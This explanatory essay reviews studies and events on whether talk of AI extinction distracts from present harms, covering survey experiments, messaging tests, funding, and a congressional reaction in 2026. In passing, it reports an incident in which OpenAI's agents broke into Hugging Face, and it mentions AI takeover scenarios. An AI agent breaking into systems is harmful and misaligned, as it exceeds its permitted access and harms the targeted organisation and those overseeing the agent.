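Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the best test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and allowed nobody to take part twice.

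In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how dramatic the prose was.

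Participants then rated possible effects of AI in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an effect or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the effect happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the article doesn't report that figure.

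| Rating (scale) | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing catastrophe (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

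The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on a five-step scale and the rest not moving. The effect is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

Only one result for present harms supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests, and the larger study in June found a small rise instead. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear significant even if the headlines had no effect.

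In every group, people rated AI as both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them. They also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is odd because extinction would presumably be much worse than biased hiring software. A ten-point scale may leave people too little room to express the difference.

Participants can also raise their scores for every danger on the list, whereas an editor has to choose which dangers go on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank the risks in the first two studies, which is closer to an editor's choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines once also only weakly approximates months of news. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the article's title, saying that discussion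 of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Many people also seem to have firm priorities of their own. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a 2023 survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, followed by rejection of the idea that AI would cause extinction, at 23.4%.

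### Editors, donors and legislators

Talk of extinction could still distract institutions even if it doesn't distract individual readers. Nobody has run an experiment on editors, donors or legislators, so the evidence is what they did while such talk was growing.

Extinction made up too little of the news coverage of AI before late 2024 to have displaced much else. September 2026 would be a better test, but nobody has yet published a count of the coverage that the Coxon story displaced.

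Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But the main funders of work on extinction are different donors, so these grants show only that one group did not copy the other. A single agency with a fixed research budget would be a fairer test.

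Legislators are the most important case, and Swoboda and colleagues examine it as part of a wider review. They break the distraction argument into four effects that extinction talk supposedly has:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

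For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. Executives have also dominated debates about other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. As for how companies frame AI's risks, present harms can embarrass them into action. In early 2024, Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

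Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one aimed at preventing catastrophe.

The Bletchley summit is a better example for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but in saying so they concede that extinction got most of the time at this meeting.

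The review refutes the claim that extinction talk made politicians forget present harms. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many more bills on present harms California would have passed if its legislators had not also been working on the one Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

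### Jobs and children first, extinction last

The campaigners worry that talk of extinction makes people anxious without moving them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find which were most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

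They used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), which was enough to place all 18 on one scale.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and extinction scored lowest. It ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes for most groups, and highest among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth.

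The method measures which message people prefer and can't show how many people a message would move. Nobody in the study had to sign anything, but suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25% after reading about extinction. If everyone who compares the two finds jobs more compelling, extinction will lose every time, even though it would collect nearly as many signatures.

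Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's poor score:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend their existing beliefs when they get one.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, and few would guess a number that high. A scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, may therefore feel unrealistic.
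- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI. Their results count against the explanation about death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. The explanation about personal experience fits better, since a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a child.

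They also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, rose at the same time. Here too people were seeking out stories about death, which counts against the idea that they avoid the subject.

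Search data are a poor measure of mobilisation, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for "AI safety" or for one of the signatories. A single surge of interest in regulation also isn't enough to show that that interest would last longer than interest in extinction did.

All four authors work in advocacy, communications or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the others are at the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But people who advise campaigns benefit from finding that a new strategy is needed.

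The strategy they recommend is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. They want campaigners to build public pressure around jobs and children, then use it to win laws on safety testing, audits and liability that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They warn that this could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

It could also stall because worry about jobs doesn't easily become political. In the focus groups, people cared about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, began by asking why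 AI had not become a strongly polarising issue despite its expected effect on work.

### Can an article or a talk change minds?

A message can be less popular than others and still persuade people who read it closely. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and kept the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

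Afterwards those readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for these changes as Bayes factors. The factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning the answers were about 37 times as probable if the packet changed people's views as if it didn't. For AI's effect on society the factor was over 147,000. Even a very high factor is compatible with a small change in opinion.

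Although the packet was about catastrophe, the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The questions on control and safety testing differed before and after the reading, which could partly explain any change in the answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is the most trustworthy. People's expectations about AI replacing workers stayed about the same, so the packet neither crowded out that present worry nor added to it.

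Attendees at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lasted about an hour, estimated p(doom) before and after it. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but only because attendees chose from seven wide ranges and the middle answer moved up by one range. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

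| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers shifted most, which fits the weak results Field got from giving short passages to AI researchers. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts become calmer. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, was also a co-author. Some of the audience may also have answered out of politeness after hearing him.

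Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Of the participants, 79% said they were now more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether something has made them more concerned invites them to say yes, so this is weaker evidence than comparing their views before and after.

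Both Hou and colleagues and the Harvard organisers measured opinions in the same session as the reading or the talk, so how long the changes lasted is unknown. For a campaign that needs people to call a senator next month, finding that out would be more useful than another same-day result.

### A real incident or a famous name?

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first round, in July, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

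In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had sounded like scaremongering in July, but now it seemed plausible to them. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

This is useful but rough evidence about why a warning might fail. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version, for example, admitted that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Participants in July had also supported all six proposed regulations, including one requiring companies to have an off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

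The most successful message included concerns from both sides of the distraction debate. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to Hugging Face, and only then raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. Engagious also found that conservatives were more open to specific rules than to "more regulation" in general.

Who delivers the message affects how many people hear it. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These figures don't show how many viewers did anything afterwards.

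### What September 2026 changes

Ten months before Jacob Coxon resigned, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction can't hold the public's interest. Coxon's thread was largely about extinction, and it drew more attention than any message about jobs or children they had tested, which counts against their view. But they were writing about mobilising the public, and most of the visible action in September came from politicians.

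Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new federal regulator. Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced his Senate subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and House Democrats considered a select committee on AI. One House Democrat quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

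Some of this was already under way. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* notes that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had described a bill on catastrophic risks in July. Ted Cruz had already heard about the risk of extinction. In International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he recalls asking Musk on his podcast the year before how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk answered "10–20%".

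Trippenbach and colleagues expected little action on AI until the public put it near the top of its list of concerns, so the politicians' reaction is a problem for their theory. The lack of any new federal law fits the theory better. A senator gives up almost nothing by proposing a bill but has to fight a rich industry to pass it, and in October AI was still not among voters' main concerns.

September also wasn't a clean test of an extinction message, because people heard Coxon's warning alongside news of a real break-in and after months of anger about data centres. Jain and his colleagues at The Argument had suggested in June that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real, and one of them feared that only a crisis would move it. The Engagious groups suggest the same pattern. If that is right, Coxon's warning might have had much less effect without the Hugging Face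 break-in.

Petitions are the closest thing to a record of ordinary people acting, but they don't isolate the effect of hearing about extinction either. The 134,015 people who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence did what Trippenbach and colleagues hoped to encourage, but extinction was the last of several concerns listed in the statement's preamble.

A message that does badly with the average person can still recruit a committed minority. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger brought people like them into AI safety, and they think such people are unusual. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes activists at a Stop the AI Race protest in 2026 and an attack the following month. The man linked to the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.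 PauseAI condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".
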